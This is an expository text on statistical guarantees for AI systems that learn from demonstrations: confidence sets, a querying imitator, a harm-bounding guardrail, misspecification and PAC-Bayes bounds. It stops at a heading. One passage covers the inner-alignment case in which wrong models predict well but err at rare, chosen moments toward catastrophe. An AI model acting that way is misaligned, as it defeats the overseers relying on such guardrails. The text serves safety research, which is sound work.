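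Suppose that at the junction from the previous section, the rationality parameter is 10 and right is truly better by 0.1, but the prior puts 99% on the reward that favours left. The 0.95 value at risk of a policy that turns left stays at zero until the demonstrations contain at least two more right turns than left turns. The 95% confidence set contains both rewards at the start, so its bound on the same policy is 0.1, which is correct. The probability that the set ever excludes the true reward is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. The set excludes the false reward once right turns lead by eight, which takes about 17 demonstrations on average. With an even prior, a lead of four is enough, which takes about nine. In this example, the bad prior makes the value-at-risk bound wrong, while the confidence set stays valid but needs eight or nine more demonstrations to exclude the false reward.

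Computing the set is harder for realistic rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's random walk only compares pairs of rewards, so it never computes the prior-weighted average that the set requires. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) replaces this average with a product of predicted probabilities. Before each demonstration, the learner chooses any distribution over rewards and uses it to predict the next action. Monte Carlo samples, variational approximations and even single point estimates give valid sets. A poor approximation like AVRIL would make the set larger, but the coverage guarantee would still hold. *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses a running sequence of estimates in this way and finds that the set's size depends on how well they predict.

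Researchers who learn rewards from preferences, where a person says which of two behaviours is better, already use sets like these. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with probability $1-\delta$, an ellipsoid around the estimated reward contains the true reward at all times. Its squared radius grows with $\log(1/\delta)$ and with the number of reward parameters times the logarithm of elapsed time, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99% enlarges the ellipsoid only a little. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts an uncertainty penalty from a policy's estimated value to get a lower bound on its true value.

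### An imitator that knows when to ask

A learner can also apply the argument directly to the demonstrator's policy, without first inferring a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an imitator acting in a world that never resets, where one mistake could change everything that follows. The imitator can hand any decision to the demonstrator, and it learns only from those decisions.

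The imitator maintains a posterior over a countable list of demonstrator models. At each step it ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $c$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then picks each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. Where these models disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

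Suppose there are two possible actions and two top models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4, takes the second with probability 0.3, and queries with the remaining probability of 0.3.

Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 uses the Ville argument again. If the true demonstrator has prior weight $p_0$, its model stays among the top models forever with probability at least $1 - c/p_0$. As long as it does, the probability that the imitator takes any given action on its own never exceeds the probability that the demonstrator would take it.

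Theorem 1 limits the queries. With $q_t$ for the probability of a query at step $t$ and $|A|$ for the number of actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} q_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|A|}{c^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{p_0} + 12\right).$$

The sum is over infinitely many timesteps, so the query probability has to shrink towards zero, although the total number of queries may still be infinite. The query probability is cubed because a bound on the models' errors gives the square of their disagreement, and the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it queries, which adds a third factor of $q_t$.

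Theorem 5 concerns rare disasters, and assumes that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. When the true model is in the top set, the imitator's total probability of an action, including the times it queries, is at most $1+q_t$ times the demonstrator's. Multiplying these factors over the steps bounds how much more likely any sequence of events is under the imitator than under the demonstrator. So as long as the true model stays in the top set, an event the demonstrator would never cause remains impossible. For an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator, the bound also goes to zero as the event gets rarer, but extremely slowly.

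### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$ or 531,441 possible agents. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the right set. A client who always wants a star therefore quits after a single recommendation without one.

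The experiments used $c = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps involve a client and so require a real decision, and the imitator queried on about 4% of these. At step 1,000 of one run, the top models gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

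If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 2 says the true agent leaves the top set with probability at most five in a billion. That is a strong guarantee for a client who always wants a star, because the imitator could lose that client by omitting the star only if the true agent left the set. Theorem 1 is another matter. There are 17 actions (16 combinations and "no recommendation"), so its limit is

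$$17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{50}.$$

The sum of cubed probabilities over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768, so the theorem adds no constraint on this run, or on any run shorter than $10^{50}$ steps. Theorem 5 has the same constant, and over the toy example's length its limit falls below 1 only for events whose probability is under about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$ when the real agent is acting.

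Much of this looseness comes from the proof, and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether a better rate is possible, but some of it can't be avoided. Paul Christiano described a hard case in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen's Alignment Forum post about the work. The case has $N$ decisions and $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. At one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with the correct action. The learner can't tell these situations apart, so it has to query every time. The number of queries then grows as one over the prior weight of the truth, so a weight of one in a million could mean a million queries.

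Cohen agreed but thought the case unrealistic, because most wrong models would mispredict something ordinary early on. If each answer removes half the competing weight, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Christiano replied that this argument fails for a model that predicts competently and errs only at rare, well-chosen moments. The travel agency example can't settle the disagreement because all its wrong models err on everyday recommendations, which makes them easy to rule out.

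In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy proposed a remedy for the case where the demonstrator never acts at random. The learner assumes a limit on the total prior weight of dangerous hypotheses and queries the demonstrator only when those hypotheses could change which of two actions the learner favors. The number of queries then depends mostly on the ratio of that limit to the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis has a weight of one in a million and the dangerous ones total at most ten in a million, a few dozen queries would be enough. Christiano accepted the argument but gave significant probability to the ratio being $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

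*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) does not use a posterior. Its agent asks a mentor for help whenever the current situation is too far from those it has already asked about.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set to decide whether an AI system should be allowed to act. Their hypotheses are theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Replacing the unknown true theory with the most pessimistic theory in the top set gives

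$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \theta^*) \le \max_{\theta \in \text{top set}} \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \theta).$$

If $c$ is below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at all times and for all actions. A guardrail can then block any action whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold.

They also prove a simpler bound that needs no ranking. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior weight and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by $\delta p_0$. With a prior weight of one in a million and $\delta$ at 1%, this division multiplies the product by 100 million. The bound can then show that an action has at most a 1% chance of harm only if every theory that predicts certain harm has a posterior weight below one in ten billion. With the top set, a weight below one in 100 million for each such theory is enough.

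A tighter rule uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. With independent data, that theory will eventually predict at least as much harm as the true theory. But the proof doesn't show when this happens, so an engineer can't know whether that point has already passed.

The experiment used ten slot-machine arms with random rewards, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. Each arm's average reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 possible theories. An episode lasted up to 25 pulls. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $c$ close to zero blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With $c$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of $c$, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the harm probability over the posterior.

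For 95% confidence in this experiment, $c$ has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is a cautious setting. Bengio and colleagues found that for larger values of $c$, the inequality held much more often than the theory guarantees. However, this was because of the less dangerous actions. When they looked only at actions with a true harm probability of 50%, large values of $c$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. They also drew the hidden values uniformly, as the prior assumed, which favoured the posterior average in the comparison.

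Even a correct bound on each action leaves a lot of risk over an episode. If every pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%.

The paper gives another reason to prefer the worst case to an average. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that a sensor has recorded harm predict the same data as long as the sensor works, so their relative weights stay as the prior set them. The same is true of rewards that explain a demonstrator's choices equally well, so a posterior average or quantile depends on the prior however much data there is. The confidence set contains both rewards or neither, so if it contains the true one, the worst-case regret takes the other into account too.

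### Does the prior wash out?

With enough demonstrations, an ordinary credible bound might do, if the conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem hold. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states the theorem in full for $n$ independent observations from a model with finitely many parameters. As $n$ grows,

$$\sup_{A}\left|\Pr\big(\sqrt{n}(\theta-\hat\theta_n)\in A \mid X_1,\dots,X_n\big)-\mathcal N(0, I_{\theta^*}^{-1})(A)\right|\to 0.$$

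Here $\hat\theta_n$ is an efficient estimate such as the maximum likelihood one, and $I_{\theta^*}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish the truth from nearby parameter values. The posterior approaches a normal curve with the same width as the estimate's own sampling error, which is why credible and confidence intervals end up agreeing. The conditions are that

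- the model is correct and varies smoothly near the truth,
- the truth is not on the edge of the parameter space,
- the Fisher information is nonsingular, meaning that the data are informative in every direction,
- the prior density is positive and continuous at the truth,
- the posterior concentrates around the truth.

The theorem does not give the sample size needed for accurate coverage. When the true failure rate is 5%, the Beta(1, 99) bound meets all the theorem's conditions, yet its coverage is still only about 93% after 10,000 runs.

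Learned rewards can violate the theorem's conditions. If two neighbouring rewards lead to the same choices, the Fisher information is singular and the prior's influence never disappears. The theorem can also fail when the model has infinitely many parameters, which is how Neiswanger and Ramdas explain the Bayesian band that never recovered. It does hold for some of these models in special cases. *A semi-parametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem at rate $n^{-3/2}$ for frequency estimation* (2026) proves that credible intervals for a frequency reach their stated coverage in the limit, even though the model also contains an unknown function. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) replaces the usual smoothness conditions with the assumption that the logarithm of the posterior is concave, which a posterior over rewards may not satisfy.

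### The truth has to be on the list

All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true demonstrator, reward or theory is among the hypotheses. For a softmax demonstrator, the hypotheses must also include the true value of the rationality parameter. The engineer doesn't have to know this value, because each hypothesis can pair a reward with a possible value. If ten values get equal weight and one of them is correct, the true pair starts with a tenth of the weight its reward would have had alone, and the Ville argument works as before.

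A longer list is more likely to contain the true demonstrator but leaves less prior weight for each entry. As an extreme case, Cohen and colleagues suggest listing every program that computes a policy in linear time, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of length. A demonstrator who takes 1,000 bits to describe would start with a weight of around $10^{-301}$. The Ville argument still applies, but once the engineer sets $c$ low enough to keep the true model in the top set, their limit on queries grows with the fourth power of one over that weight. They also concede that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly. If the real demonstrator isn't on the list, there is no $\theta^*$ and the argument doesn't apply.

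## What goes wrong when the model of the demonstrator is wrong?

Bayes' rule still produces a posterior when every candidate hypothesis is false. The posterior narrows as data arrive, just as it would if the model were right, so an engineer can't tell from its width that the model is wrong.

### Where the posterior ends up

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, study $n$ independent observations from a distribution $P_0$ that need not belong to the model. Under regularity conditions, the posterior gathers around the parameter value

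$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average log-probability, in nats, that the hypothesis loses compared with the truth when predicting an observation. When no hypothesis is true, the posterior moves to those with the least divergence. Bengio and colleagues note that their theories of the world behave in the same way if the data are independent. If none of those theories is true, the real chance of harm may be higher than any of the favoured theories predicts.

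The hypothesis closest to the demonstrator can still give a terrible policy, because the demonstrator's most frequent choices contribute most of the divergence. Suppose a car learns from a driver by modelling the driver's choices with a softmax, using a rationality parameter of 10 and two candidate rewards. Under the true reward, turning right at a junction is better than turning left by 0.1, and stopping at a pedestrian crossing is better than driving on by 1. The false reward reverses the sign of both differences. Of every 100 choices, 99 are at junctions and one is at a crossing. The driver always stops for pedestrians but turns left 60% of the time out of habit, whereas the softmax under the true reward predicts 27%.

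Each left turn favours the false reward by 1 nat and each right turn favours the true one by 1 nat, so the 99 junctions favour the false reward by 19.8 nats on average. The stop favours the true reward by 10 nats. A typical hundred choices therefore multiplies the odds of the false reward by $e^{9.8}$, or about 18,000, and the car learns to drive through crossings although the driver stopped at every one. If two in every hundred choices were at crossings instead of one, the posterior would settle on the true reward. The inferred reward therefore depends on how often each situation occurs as well as on what the driver wants.

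### Five copies of every choice

Even when the posterior centres on the right value, its width can be wrong. Let $V$ be the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^\dagger$, and $D$ the variance of the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood there. For large $n$,

$$\text{posterior covariance} \approx \frac{V^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{sampling covariance} \approx \frac{V^{-1} D\, V^{-1}}{n}.$$

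The sampling covariance describes how much the estimate varies between datasets. If the model is correct, $D = V$ and the sampling covariance matches the posterior covariance. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes that measurements have variance 1 when their true variance is $\sigma^2$, so the credible interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sigma$. Its coverage approaches 0 as $\sigma$ grows and 1 as $\sigma$ shrinks.

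Repeated data cause the same problem. Suppose an engineer has 20 independent measurements of some quantity, each with variance 1, but the logging software records each one five times. The average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.224. A learner that counts 100 measurements reports $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, which is too small by a factor of $\sqrt5$. Its 95% interval extends 0.196 either side of the average, or only 0.877 true standard deviations, so its coverage is

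$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt5}\right) - 1 \approx 0.62,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With 20,000 measurements recorded five times each, the interval would be much narrower, but its coverage would still be 62%.

Demonstrations can easily contain repeats of this kind. For example, a driver decides once to change lanes, and the car records dozens of steering commands. In the earlier junction example, logging one mistaken left turn five times has exactly the same effect as raising the rationality parameter from 10 to 50.

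The confidence sets from the previous section fail too, because the true reward's weight no longer follows a fair game. With equal prior weights, the chance that a 95% set ever excludes the true reward rises from 1.8% to 37% when each turn is counted five times.

Statisticians can correct the width by estimating both $V$ and $D$ and using the sampling covariance, called the sandwich covariance. For repeated data, they also need to know which records belong to the same choice. In large samples, this correction restores coverage of $\theta^\dagger$, which is enough when $\theta^\dagger$ is the quantity of interest. It doesn't help in the example of the car at the crossing, where the closest hypothesis is the wrong reward.

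### When the posterior doesn't settle

Kleijn and van der Vaart assume that the posterior concentrates around the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that in some simple regressions this takes far more data than one would expect. They fitted linear models with up to 50 predictors to data in which only four predictors mattered. Each data point was equally likely to be an ordinary noisy one or an "easy" one, in which the predictors and the outcome were all exactly zero. The models included the true regression function, and their only false assumption was that every data point is equally noisy.

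The standard posterior moved towards models with more and more predictors. It predicted badly and underestimated its prediction error. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the same method worked very well. With the easy points, it recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it would never recover with infinitely many predictors, but they have not proved this.

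The easy points cause the problem because their predictors are zero, so the coefficients have no effect there. A mixture of very different regression functions therefore gives precise predictions at those points and vague ones elsewhere. This matches the uneven noise better than any single model can, so the mixture has a high likelihood even though the individual models in it are bad.

Their remedy raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

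$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta).$$

This is also known as tempering. Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary Bayes, and $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged. PAC-Bayes uses the same form with a measured loss in place of the log-likelihood. Estimating $\eta$ by ordinary Bayesian methods doesn't work, because they score the mixture of models and so pick a value too close to 1. For each candidate $\eta$, Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm adds up the expected log-loss of predicting each data point with a single model drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier points. It then picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total, which was about 0.4 in one example with 100 data points.

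SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. The longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), reports that standard alternatives such as cross-validation also had serious problems on these data.

However, these experiments measured prediction error and overconfidence, not the coverage of credible sets. Tempering divides the whole posterior covariance by $\eta$, so it can restore coverage in large samples only if $D$ is a multiple of $V$. This holds when every choice is copied five times, and $\eta = 1/5$ then corrects the error exactly. With several parameters, one number usually can't correct every direction. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that, without a correction, coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

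Tempering also does not change which hypothesis is closest. In the car example with $\eta = 0.1$, the odds of the false reward still grow by a factor of about 2.7 with every hundred choices.

### Rewards that demonstrations can't separate

Several rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well, in which case there is no single closest one. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for the first:

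$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the demonstrator's choices stay the same and no amount of data can reveal $\Phi$. Regret is a difference between two returns, so it doesn't change either, and a regret bound is unaffected.

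*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on a proof that only this change to the reward, and one similarly harmless change, leave a softmax demonstrator's policy the same. An engineer who knew the whole policy, the rationality parameter, the discount factor and the dynamics (how actions lead from state to state) could therefore recover how the true reward ranks all policies.

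An optimal demonstrator reveals much less about the reward. If a driver never hits a pedestrian, the demonstrations don't show whether a collision is a hundred or a million times worse than a short delay. The regret of a policy that occasionally hits someone depends on this ratio, and the prior determines the estimate of the ratio however many demonstrations there are. Ambiguity about the reward can also become harmful if the robot moves to an environment with different dynamics, because rewards that were equivalent before may now favour different actions.

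A natural Bayesian response to both problems is to use a richer model of people. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate survey models that allow for risk aversion or hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the near future. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward and a more accurate model reduced them.

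But a richer model is also harder to identify from demonstrations. A demonstrator who maximises return under a reward $R$ behaves exactly like one who minimises it under $-R$. If the learner considers both hypotheses, their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that infers the reward and the model of behaviour together, preferring simple pairs, always has degenerate solutions available.

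A confidence set that contains the true pair also contains $-R$. A policy that is optimal for $R$ is the worst possible policy under $-R$, so the bound from this set is valid but may be too large to use.

### How much damage can a small error do?

No model of a human demonstrator is exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They write the reward as a function of parameters $\theta$ and estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood.

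The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

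The encouraging result is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's real policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, and the average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound. The bound requires the data to identify a single best reward, with none of the ambiguity just described. It also requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, where $c$ measures how sharply it curves. Roughly, if increasing a parameter makes an action less attractive, increasing it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this second condition fails.

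There is also a bound on the divergence caused by a wrong discount. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount of 0.95 and a true discount of 0.9, the bound is 80 nats. The bound implies that the error shrinks as the discounts get closer, but it is too loose to certify anything.

Their experiments were more reassuring than the formula. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then inferred the pad's location using models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error fell without sudden jumps as the share of the imitation policy in the model increased. However, they inferred only one number, and they measured the error of a single estimate, not the coverage of a posterior.

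Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. They object that most real problems don't have a unique best reward, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They instead measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when the rankings agree, to 1. They prove that under any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including the softmax, two policies can be almost identical even when their rewards are at distance 1.

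Suppose that one demonstrator turns left 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%. Under the softmax, they prefer opposite turns. With a rationality parameter of 10, the two turns differ in value by only 0.0004, so choosing the wrong one adds very little raw regret. Trinh and colleagues use normalised regret for their stopping rule, and on that scale the same mistake has a regret of 2, twice that of acting at random. The result is therefore a bigger problem for normalised bounds than for raw ones.

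They also show that any error in the discount or the dynamics, however small, can lead to a large error in the reward. For the discount, the reason lies in potential shaping. If the learner assumes $\gamma$ and the correct value is $\gamma'$, shaping that looks harmless to the learner really changes the return by

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The sum depends on the path, and if $\Phi$ is large enough, the sum can outweigh the original reward even when the two discounts are nearly equal. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but that would require the true reward to be among those that remain.

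The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues describe average errors under conditions that exclude the worst cases, while Skalse and Abate examine what is possible without those conditions. A guarantee has to cover the worst case unless the engineer can show that it doesn't arise. To use Hong and colleagues' bound, the engineer would need to know $c$ and the distance between the model and the real person, neither of which can be determined from the demonstrations.

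### Does it help to estimate the rationality parameter?

According to Skalse and Abate, a learner that assumes the wrong rationality parameter still ranks all policies correctly if it sees the demonstrator's full policy. The softmax depends only on the product of the parameter and the action values, so a learner that assumes 50 when the true value is 10 infers a reward one-fifth of the true size. A bound on raw regret would then be five times too low even with unlimited data, while a bound on normalised regret would be unaffected.

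This is consistent with Brown and Niekum's experiment, in which a value of 50 often pushed the bound below the true regret. They had few demonstrations and fixed the size of the reward, so the learner couldn't compensate by shrinking it.

With the size fixed, the learner can estimate the parameter along with the reward, and the confidence-set guarantee still applies if the true pair of parameter and reward is on the list. If people don't follow a softmax, estimating the parameter only finds the softmax that best fits their choices. In the car example, the best-fitting parameter falls from 10 to about 1, and the odds of the false reward then grow by about 28% per hundred choices instead of 18,000-fold. The car still becomes confident in the false reward, but takes roughly 40 times as long.

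### Bad model or bad computation?

All of these failures would occur even if the posterior were computed exactly. Errors in computing it are a separate and often easier problem. More samples reduce the random error of a Markov chain. Variational methods can get the posterior's width wrong, as AVRIL did, but Wang and Blei prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that under a wrong model the variational posterior still centres on the hypothesis closest in KL divergence, so a better approximation wouldn't centre it on a better reward. Some engineers train an ensemble of reward models from different random starts and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. If all the models use the same softmax and the same demonstrations, their estimates can agree and still be wrong.

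Simulation can separate errors in the computation from errors in the model of the demonstrator, as it did for AVRIL. If the engineer draws the rewards from the prior and the demonstrations from the assumed softmax, low coverage suggests an error in the computation. A method that passes this test could still fail with real people, who may not follow the softmax.

To test the model itself, the engineer can compare its predictions with what the demonstrator does, which Bayesians call a predictive check. In the car example, a stop at a crossing has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the false reward, so repeated stops would soon expose the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar warning sign in one of their runs. After about 90 data points, the mixture had predicted better than the best single model by a margin so large that its probability would be below $e^{-30}$ if the model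 and prior were right.

A failed check is a good reason not to use a bound, but passing a check doesn't restore coverage. No check on the demonstrations can distinguish a person who maximises $R$ from one who minimises $-R$, because the two always make the same choices. A few dozen turns are also too few to distinguish a driver who goes left 50.1% of the time from one who goes left 49.9% of the time.

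## What does a PAC-Bayes bound prove?

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the loss on future runs without assuming anything about why the demonstrator acted as they did. An engineer runs policies in sampled environments, records the loss of each run, and calculates the bound from those losses. A Bayesian learner does have to assume something about why people act, so a driver who turns left out of habit can mislead it.

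The "Bayes" in the name comes from a prior and a posterior, both distributions over policies. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) warns against reading these terms in their usual Bayesian sense. The prior can't depend on the data used for the bound, but the posterior can, and no likelihood has to link them.

### The theorem

Let $E_1,\dots,E_N$ be environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution. Write $C(\pi)$ for a policy's expected cost over that distribution and $\hat C(\pi)$ for its average cost in the $N$ sampled environments. The engineer fixes a prior $P_0$ before seeing the sample, then chooses a posterior $P$ by any method at all. $C(P)$ and $\hat C(P)$ are the same two costs averaged over policies drawn from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every posterior $P$ satisfies

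$$C(P) \le \hat C(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The right-hand side is the certificate, and the engineer can compute all of it.

In supervised learning, this theorem bounds a classifier's error rate. Majumdar and colleagues applied it to policies by treating each run as a single data point. The theorem uses only a run's total cost, so it still holds when errors compound within a run, as they do in behaviour cloning. However, it requires the environments to be independent of each other.

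The KL term measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a set of policies that holds a share $s$ of the prior's mass, the divergence is $\ln(1/s)$. A divergence of five nats therefore corresponds to restricting the prior to a set that holds about 1/148 of its mass.

If the prior gives $M$ policies equal weight and the posterior picks one, the KL term is $\ln M$ nats. Apart from the $\ln(2\sqrt N)$ term, this gives the ordinary union bound, which adds up the chance of a wrong estimate over all $M$ candidates. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) presents PAC-Bayes as an extension of that argument to infinite sets. In one of its examples, the best of 100 classifiers errs on 26% of 1,000 test cases, and its true error rate is below 32.2% with 95% confidence. In another, a network has about a million weights, each either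 +1 or −1, and classifies 10,000 training images perfectly. The KL term for picking one such network is 693,000 nats, and the bound on its error rate is 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58), which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

A posterior spread over many policies can have a much smaller KL divergence from the prior than one concentrated near a single policy. Take a single weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the prior, while one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.01 has 4.6. If the policy works just as well when its weights are a little off, the wider posterior gives a tighter bound.

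### Four steps to the bound

The proof starts with one policy that the engineer fixed in advance. It measures the gap between observed cost $q$ and expected cost $p$ with the binary KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they separate. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, a note that first circulated in 2004, proves that for costs between 0 and 1 and at least eight environments,

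$$\mathbb E_S\Big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat C(\pi)\|C(\pi))}\Big] \le 2\sqrt N,$$

where $\mathbb E_S$ averages over possible samples. So large gaps must be exponentially rare. When each run simply succeeds or fails, the true failure rate cancels out of the expectation, which is then the same for every policy. For $N=500$ it is about 29, and the limit $2\sqrt N$ is 45. The proof uses the independence of the environments and the limits on the cost only in this step.

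Next, average over the prior:

$$M_S = \mathbb E_{\pi\sim P_0}\Big[e^{N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat C(\pi)\|C(\pi))}\Big], \qquad \mathbb E_S[M_S] \le 2\sqrt N.$$

Each policy satisfies the inequality, so any weighted average over policies does too. The proof only requires swapping the order of two averages, one over samples and one over policies, which is valid because $P_0$ is the same for every sample.

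The third step uses Markov's inequality. A nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, so $M_S \le 2\sqrt N/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This argument is close to the gambler's argument behind the Bayesian confidence sets, but uses a function of measured costs instead of the likelihood ratio.

$M_S$ depends on the sample and the prior but not on the posterior, so a good sample is good for every posterior the engineer might later choose.

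The last step, the change of measure, carries the result from the prior to the posterior. For any function $h$ of the policy,

$$\mathbb E_{P}[h] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln \mathbb E_{P_0}\big[e^{h}\big].$$

To see why, rewrite the average over $P_0$ as an average over $P$, which multiplies $e^h$ by $P_0/P$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and the average of $\ln(P_0/P)$ under $P$ is minus the KL divergence. Setting $h = N\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat C(\pi)\|C(\pi))$, and using the convexity of kl to move the average inside it, gives

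$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat C(P)\,\|\,C(P)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, turns this into the square-root form.

### Why the prior need not be right

The proof uses the prior twice, as weights for an average over policies and as the reference distribution in the KL divergence. Neither use assumes that the prior gives good policies high probability. Majumdar and colleagues note that the prior can encode knowledge of the task but need not be "true" in any Bayesian sense.

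A bad prior loosens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it. Suppose an engineer has 500 environments, sets $\delta$ to 1%, and gets a posterior that is the prior restricted to the policies that work, with an average cost of 0.02 in the sample. If those policies had half of the prior's mass, the binary KL form certifies an expected cost of at most 0.059. If they had only a millionth, it certifies 0.092. If the prior gives the chosen policies no mass, the KL divergence is infinite and the engineer gets no certificate. By contrast, the overconfident Beta(1, 99) prior gave a tight credible bound that was wrong in about three-quarters of datasets.

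However, the prior must not depend on the sampled environments. If an engineer centres the prior on the policy that performed best in those environments, the second step of the proof fails. The prior can depend on other data, such as demonstrations recorded elsewhere.

### One case in numbers

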